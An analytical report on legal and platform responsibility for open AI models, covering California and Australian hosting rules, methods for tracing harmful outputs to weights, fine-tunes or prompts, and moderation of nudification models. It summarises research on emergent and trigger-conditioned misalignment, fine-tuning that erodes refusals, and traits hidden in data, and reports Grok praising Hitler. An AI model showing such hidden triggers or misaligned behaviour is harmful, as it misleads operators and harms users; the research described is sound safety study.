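SB 1000 seems not to have changed the hosting duty itself, but removing the threshold makes that duty much broader. Before, a platform could argue that most of its uploaders were too small to owe disclosures, so their models lacked nothing the law required. Now a hobbyist's image model may need disclosures too. The stranger's LoRA is a harder case, because it generates nothing by itself and may not be a "system". If the stranger fused it into the base weights and uploaded the merged model, that model would look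 much more like a system.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes this expansion as one of several "minor adjustments". Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, mainly wanted to update the law to match current labelling technology. He was concerned that social media companies had to read only labels that followed common standards, while AI developers did not have to use those standards. The analysis listed no opposition to the bill in June.

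A related duty on licensors soon drew opposition. The 2024 Act required a provider that knew a licensee had disabled the disclosures to revoke the licence within 96 hours. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. In *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, that GitHub had misdescribed how such licences work and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway.

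The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, grants copyright permission irrevocably, while the GNU General Public Licence ends if a user breaks its terms. But neither licence lets a developer withdraw permission just because a user has broken a Californian law on labelling.

The final version of SB 1000 partly solves the problem. If Black Forest Labs learns that the photo editor's developer has disabled the disclosures, it has 72 hours to revoke the developer's permission or send a notice. Once notified, the developer has 96 hours to restore the disclosures or stop using the model, and must report which it did. If the developer does not report back, or reports doing neither, Black Forest Labs must inform the attorney general. Black Forest Labs can therefore comply without revoking the permission, and the state can forbid the developer's conduct whatever the licence allows.

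Morrison Foerster also notes that providers do not have to monitor their licensees. The duty applies only when a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system. Someone who downloads the weights under a pseudonym and modifies them without saying so is unlikely to receive a notice.

The hosting duty may also face a challenge in court. X sued California over another law, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes. Pillsbury reports that a federal court struck down much of that law in 2025 because federal law took precedence. The federal law was Section 230, and a platform could argue that AB 853 likewise punishes it for publishing someone else's information, namely the model. California could answer that it is regulating a defective tool, as Minnesota argued when xAI challenged its ban on nudification. The Trump administration has sought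 to limit state AI laws more generally. No suit against the hosting duty itself has been reported.

### How the two laws differ

| | Australia's Standard | California's hosting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Which hosts | Those that distribute models and accept uploads | Those that offer a generative system's weights or code for download |
| Main concern | Child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material | Unlabelled AI pictures, video and audio |
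| Trigger | Some duties apply from the start, others on learning of misuse | Offering a system that adds no disclosures |
| Knowledge | Awareness of misuse or a breach of terms, for the duties to respond | The platform must act "knowingly", which the Act does not define |
| Required act | Set and enforce terms, deter misuse, investigate complaints, take appropriate action | Stop offering the system |
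| Highest penalty | A$49.5 million | $5,000 per violation |

A host can check compliance with California's rule by running a model and inspecting its output. Testing can't show whether someone has used the model to abuse a child, so Australia's duties to respond depend on outside information. But being easier to check doesn't make California's rule better at preventing abuse. AB 853 doesn't stop a host from offering a LoRA that undresses people in pictures if those pictures carry the required metadata. The metadata might help the person depicted prove that a picture is fake, but they would still have to live with others having seen it.

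California also gives platforms less choice than Australia does. In Australia, a platform could respond to misuse by restricting access to a model, asking its maker for changes or deleting it. Under AB 853, a platform that knows a system lacks disclosures has to stop offering it until someone adds them.

### Whether "appropriate steps" is too vague

Australia's rules for platforms rely heavily on the word "appropriate". Appropriate steps for someone uploading a base model could include filtering the training data and testing for misuse, while a LoRA that imitates watercolours might require no steps. The Standard refers to the risk, the nature of the material and the scale and reach of the service, but it does not list steps for uploaders.

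Vague duties combined with large penalties can lead hosts to remove too much. If a file is worth $5 to its host, even a one-in-a-million chance of an A$49.5 million penalty is reason enough to delete it.

That calculation exaggerates the danger, because the Standard penalises a platform only for failing in its own duties, for instance by ignoring a credible report, and not merely for having hosted a model that somebody misused. A flexible standard is also easier to apply as the technology changes, whereas a fixed list written in 2024 would probably have left out some safeguards that developers now use. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty without changing the law by publishing examples of adequate steps for a base model, a LoRA and a merged model.

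Some critics object more to duties that assume the wrong amount of control than to vague wording. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should depend on "an actor's actual knowledge and control", and that lawmakers too often imagine a single company supervising everything downstream. Most of the Australian duties meet this standard, because platforms control their own terms, complaints systems and files, and do not have to monitor a model after someone downloads it. Section 22 is harder to reconcile with the standard, because it requires platforms to deter misuse before they know of any. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users store.

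### The cost to small hosts

Neither law exempts small hosts. A university that lets students upload models to a shared website could count as a model distribution platform in Australia and a hosting platform in California. By contrast, AB 853 applies to social media companies only if they have more than two million monthly users.

A small host in Australia needs suitable terms, a reporting tool, written procedures and a trained person to investigate complaints. Much of this costs about the same whether the site has forty models or two million. A volunteer who runs a site may decide to close it or block Australians, and a few large companies would then distribute an even larger share of open models.

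The reply is that small hosts will receive few complaints and can copy their terms from someone else. Which measures are appropriate also depends partly on a service's scale and reach. This helps, but exempting small hosts from everything except the duty to act on credible reports would be more reassuring. A complete exemption would go too far, because even a tiny site can do serious harm if it specialises in abusive models.

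Slater describes a precedent for a broader exemption. After open-source developers protested, California revised a law requiring operating systems to collect users' ages so that it exempted software whose licence lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. A similar exemption would not suit hosting platforms, because it would exempt many of the models the duty is supposed to cover. Slater also mentions the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which has lighter rules for certain organisations that look after open-source software. Those rules seem a better precedent for a university or a volunteer project.

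### Whether uploaders will just move

If one platform removes a model, its maker can upload it to another, perhaps in a country with no such rules. People can also share files without a host. The correspondence with GitHub suggests this problem is real, since eSafety believed a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still available after the original had gone. The British company blocked its nudify services only in Australia, where a determined user can disguise their location or find a competitor.

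Supporters of platform duties can accept all this and still think removal helps. Someone who collects abusive models will keep looking, but a teenager who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate on a whim may give up if the first few searches find nothing. Large platforms also offer search, download counts, sample pictures and comments, which help people find a model that works. A bare link on an obscure site offers little of this.

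The effect depends on how many hosts have similar duties. If only Hugging Face enforced them, people could turn to Civitai or GitHub instead. This is a good reason for eSafety to pursue GitHub even though the rules fit it awkwardly, provided it doesn't treat every page of code as a model. It is also a reason to judge these laws by whether abusive models become harder to obtain anywhere, since one platform could delete more of them while the same files moved to another.

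## Whether a harmful behaviour can be traced to one layer

Rules that assign duties to particular parties assume that someone can find out which layer produced a harmful output. The obvious way to find out is to change one layer, keep the others the same, and check whether the harmful behaviour goes away.

### Changing one layer at a time

Suppose the companion app runs on a stranger's fine-tune of gpt-oss-20b, and one of its replies advises a user to stop taking heart medication. The investigator tests the fine-tune by swapping in OpenAI's original weights and generating the reply again with the same system prompt, conversation, software and settings. The investigator then restores the fine-tune and tests the system prompt by replacing it with a plain one.

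Because replies vary, the investigator has to generate many from each version and compare how often they are harmful. If each version produces *n* replies, and the harmful shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference between them is

√( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

If the harmful behaviour appears in 2 percent of one version's replies and 3 percent of the other's, and each version gave 1,000 replies, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 percentage points, so the one-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 replies from each, the standard error falls to 0.2 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

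The photo editor is easier to test. Setting the LoRA's strength to 0 gives exactly the base model, and image software usually lets people reuse the random noise a picture starts from. The investigator can therefore generate a picture from the same noise with and without the LoRA and compare the two results.

The base weights are harder to test because removing them leaves no model. An investigator has to replace them with another model's weights, and the result depends on which model they choose. Black Forest Labs' weights look responsible for everything the photo editor does if the replacement cannot draw people, but they may look responsible for none of it if the replacement is a rival's equally capable model. To choose a fair comparison, the investigator has to decide what a careful developer would have released, and no experiment can settle that.

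Researchers also have to label thousands of replies as harmful or harmless, and they usually use another model to do it. Its labels may change just because fine-tuning has changed the style of the answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends checking for this by having the same labelling model score answers to harmless prompts, and having a native speaker read a sample without knowing which version of the tested model wrote each answer.

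### Fine-tuning on bad examples

The method has given clear results on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice, praised Nazis or argued that AI should enslave humans. It gave such misaligned answers to a selected set of questions 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 percent.

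Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models in much the same way on secure code. These models did not become misaligned, so not all fine-tuning has this effect. Misalignment from fine-tuning also occurs in open-weight models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

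In cases like these, it is fair to trace the behaviour to the fine-tune. The base weights were necessary too, but the versions OpenAI and Meta released did not show it when given the same questions.

### When a behaviour needs two layers

Other cases cannot be traced to one layer. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset in which 20 percent of the examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. They asked it eight everyday questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each without a system prompt and 100 times each with one that only told the model to lay out its answer like Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

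| | No system prompt | Coding system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned weights | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |

An investigator who starts with the original weights and no prompt can reach the dangerous combination by adding the fine-tune and the prompt in either order, and both orders are valid tests. Adding the fine-tune first makes almost no difference to the rate, and adding the prompt first makes none. In either order, the second change raises the rate by about 22 points, so whichever layer was changed second looks responsible.

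Statisticians call the extra effect of the combination an interaction. It is what remains after subtracting each layer's separate effect:

*p*(both) − *p*(fine-tune only) − *p*(prompt only) + *p*(neither)

Here it is about 22 points, nearly the whole effect. The Shapley value from game theory could still divide it by averaging over the two routes, which would assign about 11 points to each layer. But that split is a convention, and it would be the same if the prompt had been written to provoke abuse.

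Most people would probably blame the fine-tuner here, because asking for a particular layout is innocent and a model ought to cope with it. The percentages alone do not support that judgement, which depends on what each party could reasonably expect. If the prompt had told the model to be cruel, the operator would look worse even with the same percentages.

The user can also supply the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when it was a fishing trip.

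An operator who tested either model with ordinary questions would have found almost nothing wrong. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who has not seen the training data is unlikely to guess which words will bring the behaviour out. The words need not be related in meaning to the behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code under a special system prompt behaved normally by default, but misbehaved to some degree under prompts about writing code, including one about writing secure code. A fine-tuner who knows the training data therefore has much more reason to test for such triggers than an operator who downloads the model, and should at least describe the data.

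Further training doesn't reliably remove harmful behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned only on insecure code and trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then looked almost perfect when tested without a prompt, but when it was given the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were still misaligned.

### Ordinary fine-tuning and weaker safeguards

Most people who fine-tune models do not use harmful examples, but they can still weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

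The effect of fine-tuning depended on the base model as well as the data. Training on a set of school maths problems made little difference to most of the models but raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. If a maths tutor built on OLMo gives a dangerous answer, a substitution test would support both its maker's claim that the same training would have been harmless on another base and the OLMo developer's claim that the original model would have refused.

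Chance also affected harmful compliance. When Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tune three times with different random starting points, compliance typically varied by 5 points for the same model and data, and in one case by 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, similarly found that the same recipe could produce a model that fulfilled 73 or 82 percent of unsafe requests. An investigator therefore needs the actual fine-tuned model file. If the fine-tuner has deleted it, repeating the training won't produce a faithful replacement.

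The model file may also contain evidence of which layer caused a harmful behaviour. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal state. The classifier still worked at the end of the user's request in every fine-tuned version, even those that complied with most harmful requests. But its signal weakened just before the answer began, especially in versions that complied more. This suggests that fine-tuning did not erase what the base developer taught the model about harmful requests, but made the model less likely to act on it. An investigator could use this kind of measurement to support a substitution test, but it would not settle whether the base developer should have made refusals more durable.

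A fine-tune can be more or less safe than its base. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared public models on Hugging Face with the instruction-trained versions released by the original developers. Eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B scored an average of 4.9 points worse on tests with harmful requests, but one of them was Meta's own model from before instruction training. The other seven averaged 3.1 points worse, ranging from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. Han and Takahashi deliberately included some models that people had made unsafe, so the typical public fine-tune may do better. They found no average drop in safety among the models related to Qwen3-1.7B. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that started out fairly unsafe and became safer after fine-tuning.

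Even misalignment that appears only after fine-tuning may depend on the base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before a narrow fine-tune could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

A problem can also originate outside the deployment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too. A fine-tuner who bought such a dataset could read every line and see only numbers. The substitution test would correctly identify the fine-tune as the source, but whoever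 supplied the data might deserve more of the blame.

### xAI's explanations of Grok

Tracing a behaviour should be much easier when one company controls every layer, as xAI does with Grok on the social network X. Two incidents in 2025 suggest that outsiders may still have to rely on the company's own account of the cause.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. According to IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, which had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

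The explanation is plausible, because the behaviour started suddenly and was oddly specific. But xAI did not identify the employee or release enough detail for others to test its account. It also did not say whether the same change explained Grok's remarks at the time questioning the Holocaust death toll (The Decoder, 2025). Publishing the prompts was still an improvement. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* mentions only one other major AI company, Anthropic, that did so.

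In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, first said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's later, different account. According to xAI, an update to code upstream of the bot added old instructions to its prompt late on 7 July, and they stayed there for 16 hours. The company said this had nothing to do with the underlying language model. It removed the code and published the new system prompt.

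Readers of a published prompt cannot tell whether it is everything the model receives. If xAI's account is right, the July instructions came from other code, so checking the prompt file might not have revealed them.

Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* lists some of the instructions that xAI blamed for the posts, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested a prompt with nearly the same wording on GPT-4.1. The ordinary model gave no misaligned answers, but a version fine-tuned on insecure code gave many.

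This makes xAI's claim about the language model look too strong, although it does not prove that Grok's weights were partly to blame. GPT-4.1 is a different model, and the researchers asked it short questions, whereas Grok was replying to posts on X, some of them extremist. Even if Grok's weights did not change on 7 July, other weights might have responded to the same instructions harmlessly. The latest change may not be the whole cause, because the model's tendency to follow such instructions may have been there for months. With an open model, outsiders could have tested this by giving the old instructions to the same weights, but xAI had not released Grok's weights.

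Fixing a problem in one layer also does not show that it began there. On 15 July, xAI described two further faults in its new model, Grok 4, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked for its opinion, it searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI attributed both faults to how the model reasoned and used search, but dealt with them by changing the prompt.

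### The same model from different providers

An operator that rents access to an open model may not get the model its developer released. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 or R1 on one Chinese platform. They warn that a model's name does not prove which weights a company is running. The company may have fine-tuned the weights, added filters, rewritten users' prompts or sent requests to a related model. It may also have quantised the weights, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory and money.

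Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how a customer can check. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the released weights, collects several replies to each prompt, and measures how similar the replies are. The test then calculates

*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(provider, provider) − 2 · *S*(reference, provider)

where *S* is the average similarity between two replies, measured by how many positions contain the same character. If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source, and *D* should be near zero. To judge whether *D* is too large to be chance, the customer can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much.

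In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. The researchers used a strict threshold, at which they would expect to flag fewer than one service by chance. Some services differed from Meta's weights about as much as a different model would. Only two of the companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the paper discloses this, and other companies' services passed too.

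Each check cost less than a dollar, so an operator has little excuse for never running one. However, replies can differ in wording without differing in safety, and the test can miss small changes when the customer collects only a few replies. Companies have also had more than two years since then to change their services.

After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of these came from wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model chooses its words. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and other companies' versions of the model. It worried that users could not tell a fault in the model from a fault in how someone ran it.

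Moonshot's test replays a fixed set of conversations and compares how often each service uses a tool, such as a search engine. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports that in a November 2025 run, Moonshot's own service called a tool 1,958 times and the American company Fireworks' service 1,703 times, 13 percent fewer. If the companion app depends on the model to call a tool that alerts a human when a user mentions suicide, a provider whose version calls tools less often could make the app more dangerous, even though nobody has changed the system prompt.

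The cause of a harmful behaviour can be a file as small as the chat template, a short piece of code that turns a conversation into the single block of text a model receives and marks where each message begins and ends. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, published on the website of vLLM, a popular program for running models, advises people to use copies of Kimi K2 whose templates date from after particular updates, because older copies handled tools badly. Two operators with identical weights could therefore get different behaviour because one downloaded the model earlier. Moonshot, the model's developer, wrote the template, but the operator or inference company decides whether to update it.

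These tests did not measure harmful answers. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the average harmfulness of their Llama models but had no clear effect on their Mistral models. They also cite a 2024 study suggesting that very coarse quantisation, with two bits per number, makes models easier to misuse. The effect of the running service's settings can evidently depend on the weights, just as the system prompt's effect does.

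### The records a court would need

To repeat any of these tests, a court needs to know exactly what was running when the harm occurred. For the weights, the most useful record is the file's hash, or digital fingerprint. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash, so two parties can check that they have the same weights without exchanging them.

| Record | Who usually has it | How it gets lost |
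|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the base weights and fine-tune, with copies of the files | The application's developer; the repository, while it keeps the files | The uploader deletes the page, or the developer overwrites the file |
| Every version of the system prompt, with dates, and any text that other code adds | The application's developer | The developer edits the prompt without saving the old one |
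| Chat template and software versions | Whoever runs the model | An automatic update replaces them |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and LoRA strength | The application's developer; the inference company, for its default settings | Nobody logs them |
| Precision of the weights, and which company handled the request | The inference company or router | The company changes its service |
| The user's messages and the model's output | The application's developer, and sometimes the user | The developer deletes them for privacy, or never keeps them |

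The injured person usually has none of the records needed to trace the harm to one layer. A screenshot can show the companion app's reply, but not which weights or prompt produced it. The party with the best records is often the one those records might incriminate, such as an operator whose old prompts told the chatbot to discourage users from leaving.

Missing records can also hurt a party that did nothing wrong. Black Forest Labs might be able to clear itself by showing that its model refuses to undress people until somebody adds the stranger's LoRA. But it cannot run that comparison if the photo editor's developer has deleted the LoRA. So developers of base weights have good reason to want applications to keep better records.

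A hash identifies a file but doesn't prove that anybody ran it, so an operator could produce the hash of a safe model after an incident. A record is more convincing if the operator made it automatically at the time and gave a copy to somebody else. Logs can also be misleading by accident. Li and colleagues found services that reported success while returning an empty reply or an error message, so a failed safety check could go unnoticed in a log that records only success codes.

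Even with perfect records, investigators may not be able to reproduce a particular reply. On a busy server, chips may add numbers in a different order depending on what other requests they are handling. This can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change a word and then everything after it. A court would usually have to settle for evidence that the recorded combination produces such replies more often than the alternatives do.

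The need for evidence conflicts with users' privacy, because people tell a companion app things they would not want stored for years. An operator can reduce the conflict by keeping the hashes, prompt version and settings for each reply but deleting the conversation. If it also keeps a hash of the conversation, a user who has saved a copy can later prove that the copy is genuine. These records do not help when an inference company or router fails to record which settings it applied. A customer who suspects a provider needs to test its service soon after the incident, since the provider may be running something different a month later.

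### When the model runs on a private computer

If a person downloads the base weights and the LoRA and edits the colleague's photograph at home, there is no operator or inference company to keep a log. The person who made the picture holds nearly all the evidence and has good reason to delete it.

A picture's metadata sometimes shows which model made it, because several popular programs for running image models record the prompt, the settings and the model's name or hash there by default. But users can turn this off, and many social networks and messaging apps strip metadata from uploaded pictures, so a copy that a victim finds online will probably lack this information.

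Police who seize the computer can run the substitution test themselves if the model files are still on it. They learn less from a phone if the app on it sent pictures to a company's servers. In the Tennessee case, police had the perpetrator's phone, yet the plaintiffs' two complaints named different companies' models. If someone used a LoRA at home and then erased it, an investigator can test the base weights but cannot show what the LoRA added.

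## Whether hosting platforms can find and restrict harmful models

If someone uses a LoRA to edit a photograph at home and then deletes the LoRA, the page they downloaded it from may be the last place anyone could have stopped them. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, and it has to find the harmful ones before it can act on them. That is hard for files the company only stores, and considerably easier for models that run on its own machines.

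### What the platforms forbid

Hugging Face's content policy, archived by ConductAtlas, restricts sexual content used for harassment or created "without explicit consent", and any sexual content involving minors. The company may restrict other material as the technology changes, and promises to "hold consent as a core value" when it does. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that this means consent both to what users see and to how other people represent them.

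Consent is a sensible moral test, but it is hard to apply to a file. If a visitor digitally undresses the colleague in the photograph, the colleague's consent is clearly missing. The stranger's LoRA restores nude anatomy in general, so the stranger needed no particular person's permission. The case for requiring consent is stronger for a LoRA of a named actress, because it exists to depict her, but people can also use it to make non-sexual images, such as one of her in a spacesuit.

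The policy's duty on uploaders, added after eSafety intervened, covers only child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. Uploaders have no similar duty to reduce the risk that people will use a model to digitally undress adults.

GitHub bans projects that are designed for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or that encourage or even suggest making them. It judges each project in context, including how its developer configured and marketed it. GitHub took a similar approach in 2019, when it disabled copies of DeepNude, an app for making fake nude images of women that its developer had already withdrawn.

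Civitai has the simplest rule. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of real people altogether.

| | Hugging Face | GitHub | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant rule | No sexual content made without explicit consent | No projects designed for or promoting NCII | No models of real people |
| What a reviewer has to decide | Whether the people shown agreed | What the project is for | Whether the model depicts a real person |
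| A LoRA of a named actress, with no sexual description | Unclear | Probably allowed | Banned |
| The stranger's LoRA, described only as improving skin | Unclear | Probably allowed | Outside this rule |
| The same LoRA, described as a tool for undressing women | Probably banned | Banned | Outside this rule |

Civitai's rule is the easiest to enforce because reviewers don't have to guess anyone's intentions. But it also bans satire and models whose subjects consented, and it doesn't cover LoRAs that can generate nude images of anyone.

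### Reports, warnings and gates

Anyone can report a repository on Hugging Face by choosing a reason, such as a legal or ethical issue, and describing the problem. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, this opens a public discussion. That may work well for a researcher who has found errors in a dataset, but it is a bad system for the colleague, who would have to complain about the LoRA in front of its maker and users, and would advertise the tool in the process. Reports about rude comments go to the company's moderation team instead, but the page lists no private way to report a repository.

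If Hugging Face agrees with a complaint, it can remove or disable the content and suspend or close the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can write to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face promises in the policy to respond to complaints but sets no deadline for resolving them. In late October 2026 the policy was still dated April 2025, so the company had not rewritten it in response to that summer's criticism.

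Hugging Face also relies on labels. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes written documentation for the most downloaded models and a feature for flagging content. A repository's owner can add a "not for all audiences" tag, which shows a warning before the page opens. The tag protects people who don't want to see sexual material, but people who do want it can search for such tags to find it. When researchers searched for demonstrations tagged as unsafe for work, they found tools for undressing people. They also found pages on the site where users compared undressing services by price and by how well each preserved the victim's face.

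Uploaders can also gate a model, as Black Forest Labs does, by requiring people to share their contact details before downloading it. Gating gives the uploader a list of names and may deter casual misuse, but an uploader who wants an abusive LoRA to spread has no reason to gate it.

### Judging something that is both content and a tool

Gorwa and Veale consider models one of the hardest things any platform has had to moderate, because a model can contain content and also be an open-ended tool. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules. A LoRA trained on one woman's face is like content in that it contains something of her likeness, but its output depends on who uses it. It may look like an ordinary portrait if the moderator judges it as content, and judging it as a tool requires predicting how strangers will use it.

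The early cases suggest that a broad rule about consent leaves a lot to the staff's discretion. When Hugging Face removed models that imitated Xi Jinping singing, one of its co-founders cited the company's ban on impersonation without consent and the underlying project's licence. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed online. Neither president had consented, so the company's rule could not explain the difference. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, but this doesn't prove that politics influenced the removals.

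Another early case was GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from an internet forum notorious for abuse. Hugging Face first disabled the feature for trying the model in a browser, and later blocked downloads as well. The first measure was much easier to justify, because it stopped casual misuse while researchers could still download and study the model. The delay before downloads were blocked gave people time to make copies.

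### The models that moved from Civitai

When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, it removed thousands at once, and many reappeared on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them, using data from the researchers Wagner and Cetinic and a separate website that archives Civitai's pages. The archive shows each deleted model's name and sample pictures and links to one or more copies on Hugging Face.

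Under this arrangement, the archive shows what a model is for, while Hugging Face hosts the file. A moderator who searched Hugging Face for celebrities' names would miss any mirror whose page left the name out, but anyone using the archive could find that mirror in seconds.

Exact copies should still be easy to detect. Civitai lists a hash for each model file, and Hugging Face records one for each large file it stores. If Civitai shared the hashes of every file it had removed, Hugging Face could automatically find identical files without running the models. Some uploaders would avoid a match by changing one number in the file, but a person moving thousands of files in a hurry may not bother, at least until the platforms start checking.

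Civitai's ban seems to have made these models harder to find, even though copies migrated elsewhere. The mirrors that 404 Media traced amount to about a seventh of the almost 35,000 variants that Hawkins and colleagues had counted shortly before the ban. The comparison is rough, because the two counts used different methods and there may be other undiscovered copies. Even so, people who had browsed these models on Civitai, with search and comments, now had to know about an archive.

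Payment companies could threaten Civitai because it sells services to the people who make and use these models. They have less power over Hugging Face, which gives files away and presumably earns most of its money from businesses. Their pressure therefore tends to push models towards hosts that don't depend on payment companies. The ban would have achieved more if Hugging Face had adopted a similar rule in the same month.

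Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models on the platform made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. Their filenames were explicit enough for a keyword search to find them. Hugging Face removed some of the models and left others after Transformer sent it links. Hawkins and colleagues had also identified deepfake models from public names, descriptions and tags, and 96 percent of those they found depicted women. Platforms can search the same information, so they had the technical means to find these models.

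But keyword searches may be getting less useful. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED in July 2026 that Hugging Face still had dozens of models naming real people. He said their sample pictures had become suggestive rather than explicit, which he thought was probably meant to avoid attracting moderators. WIRED also reported that some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after it contacted Hugging Face, though it could not tell whether its questions were the reason.

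### How model creators respond to the rules

Most people who upload models are not making tools for abuse, and a platform needs their cooperation. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models out of personal interest. Their models covered subjects such as anime characters, Afro hairstyles and 1980s fashion.

The creators generally supported rules against explicit harms, but complained that they had no clear way of checking whether a model was safe. They had built on somebody else's base model without knowing much about its training, and were unsure how to divide responsibility between themselves, the original developer and the eventual user. Many relied on their own judgement and on feedback from their audience. This is a problem for a rule that asks uploaders to take "appropriate steps", because even a conscientious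 hobbyist may not know what those steps are.

The creators also wanted things from the platforms that have little to do with safety, including credit for their work and legal ownership of it. Hugging Face encourages creators to name the base model and data they used, and platforms promote watermarks as a way to trace pictures. The creators often used such tools to protect themselves or build a reputation. A creator who names the base model for publicity still gives an investigator a useful record. But people will use these tools when it benefits them, and the maker of an abusive LoRA has a reason to avoid being traced.

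The interviewees cared more about what other creators thought than about formal policy. Twelve of the 19 shared models on private servers on the chat service Discord, and six of those used nothing else. Hugging Face and Civitai cannot moderate models that are never uploaded to them. Private sharing is probably less common among creators overall, because Kang and colleagues recruited many of their participants through Discord. The study also doesn't show how people who deliberately make abusive models would react to a stricter rule, since nobody in the sample seems to have been making them.

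Stricter enforcement could push some well-meaning creators from public sites into private groups with less oversight. An automatic safety check at upload seems less likely to drive them away, because it would give them something they said they lacked.

### What a platform can do about stored files

Such a check could cost a host less than the number of models suggests. Suppose Hugging Face tested 100,000 image LoRAs by loading each onto its declared base model and generating twenty pictures from ordinary prompts that don't request nudity. At five seconds a picture, this would take about 2,800 hours on one GPU and cost $5,600 at $2 an hour. A nudity classifier could then flag the LoRAs that produced nude images, and a person could review those.

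The check would miss a LoRA that responds only to an unusual word its maker has shared with other users, or one that is dangerous only when combined with another LoRA. It would also flag many lawful erotic models. It can therefore help platforms decide which files to review more closely, but it is not a good basis for automatic deletion.

It is reasonable to expect a platform to find stored models that advertise an abusive purpose, remove exact copies of files it has already banned, and act promptly on specific complaints. Hugging Face has not done all of this reliably. A platform cannot realistically find every file that somebody could misuse, and once a file has spread, removing it mainly makes it less convenient to get.

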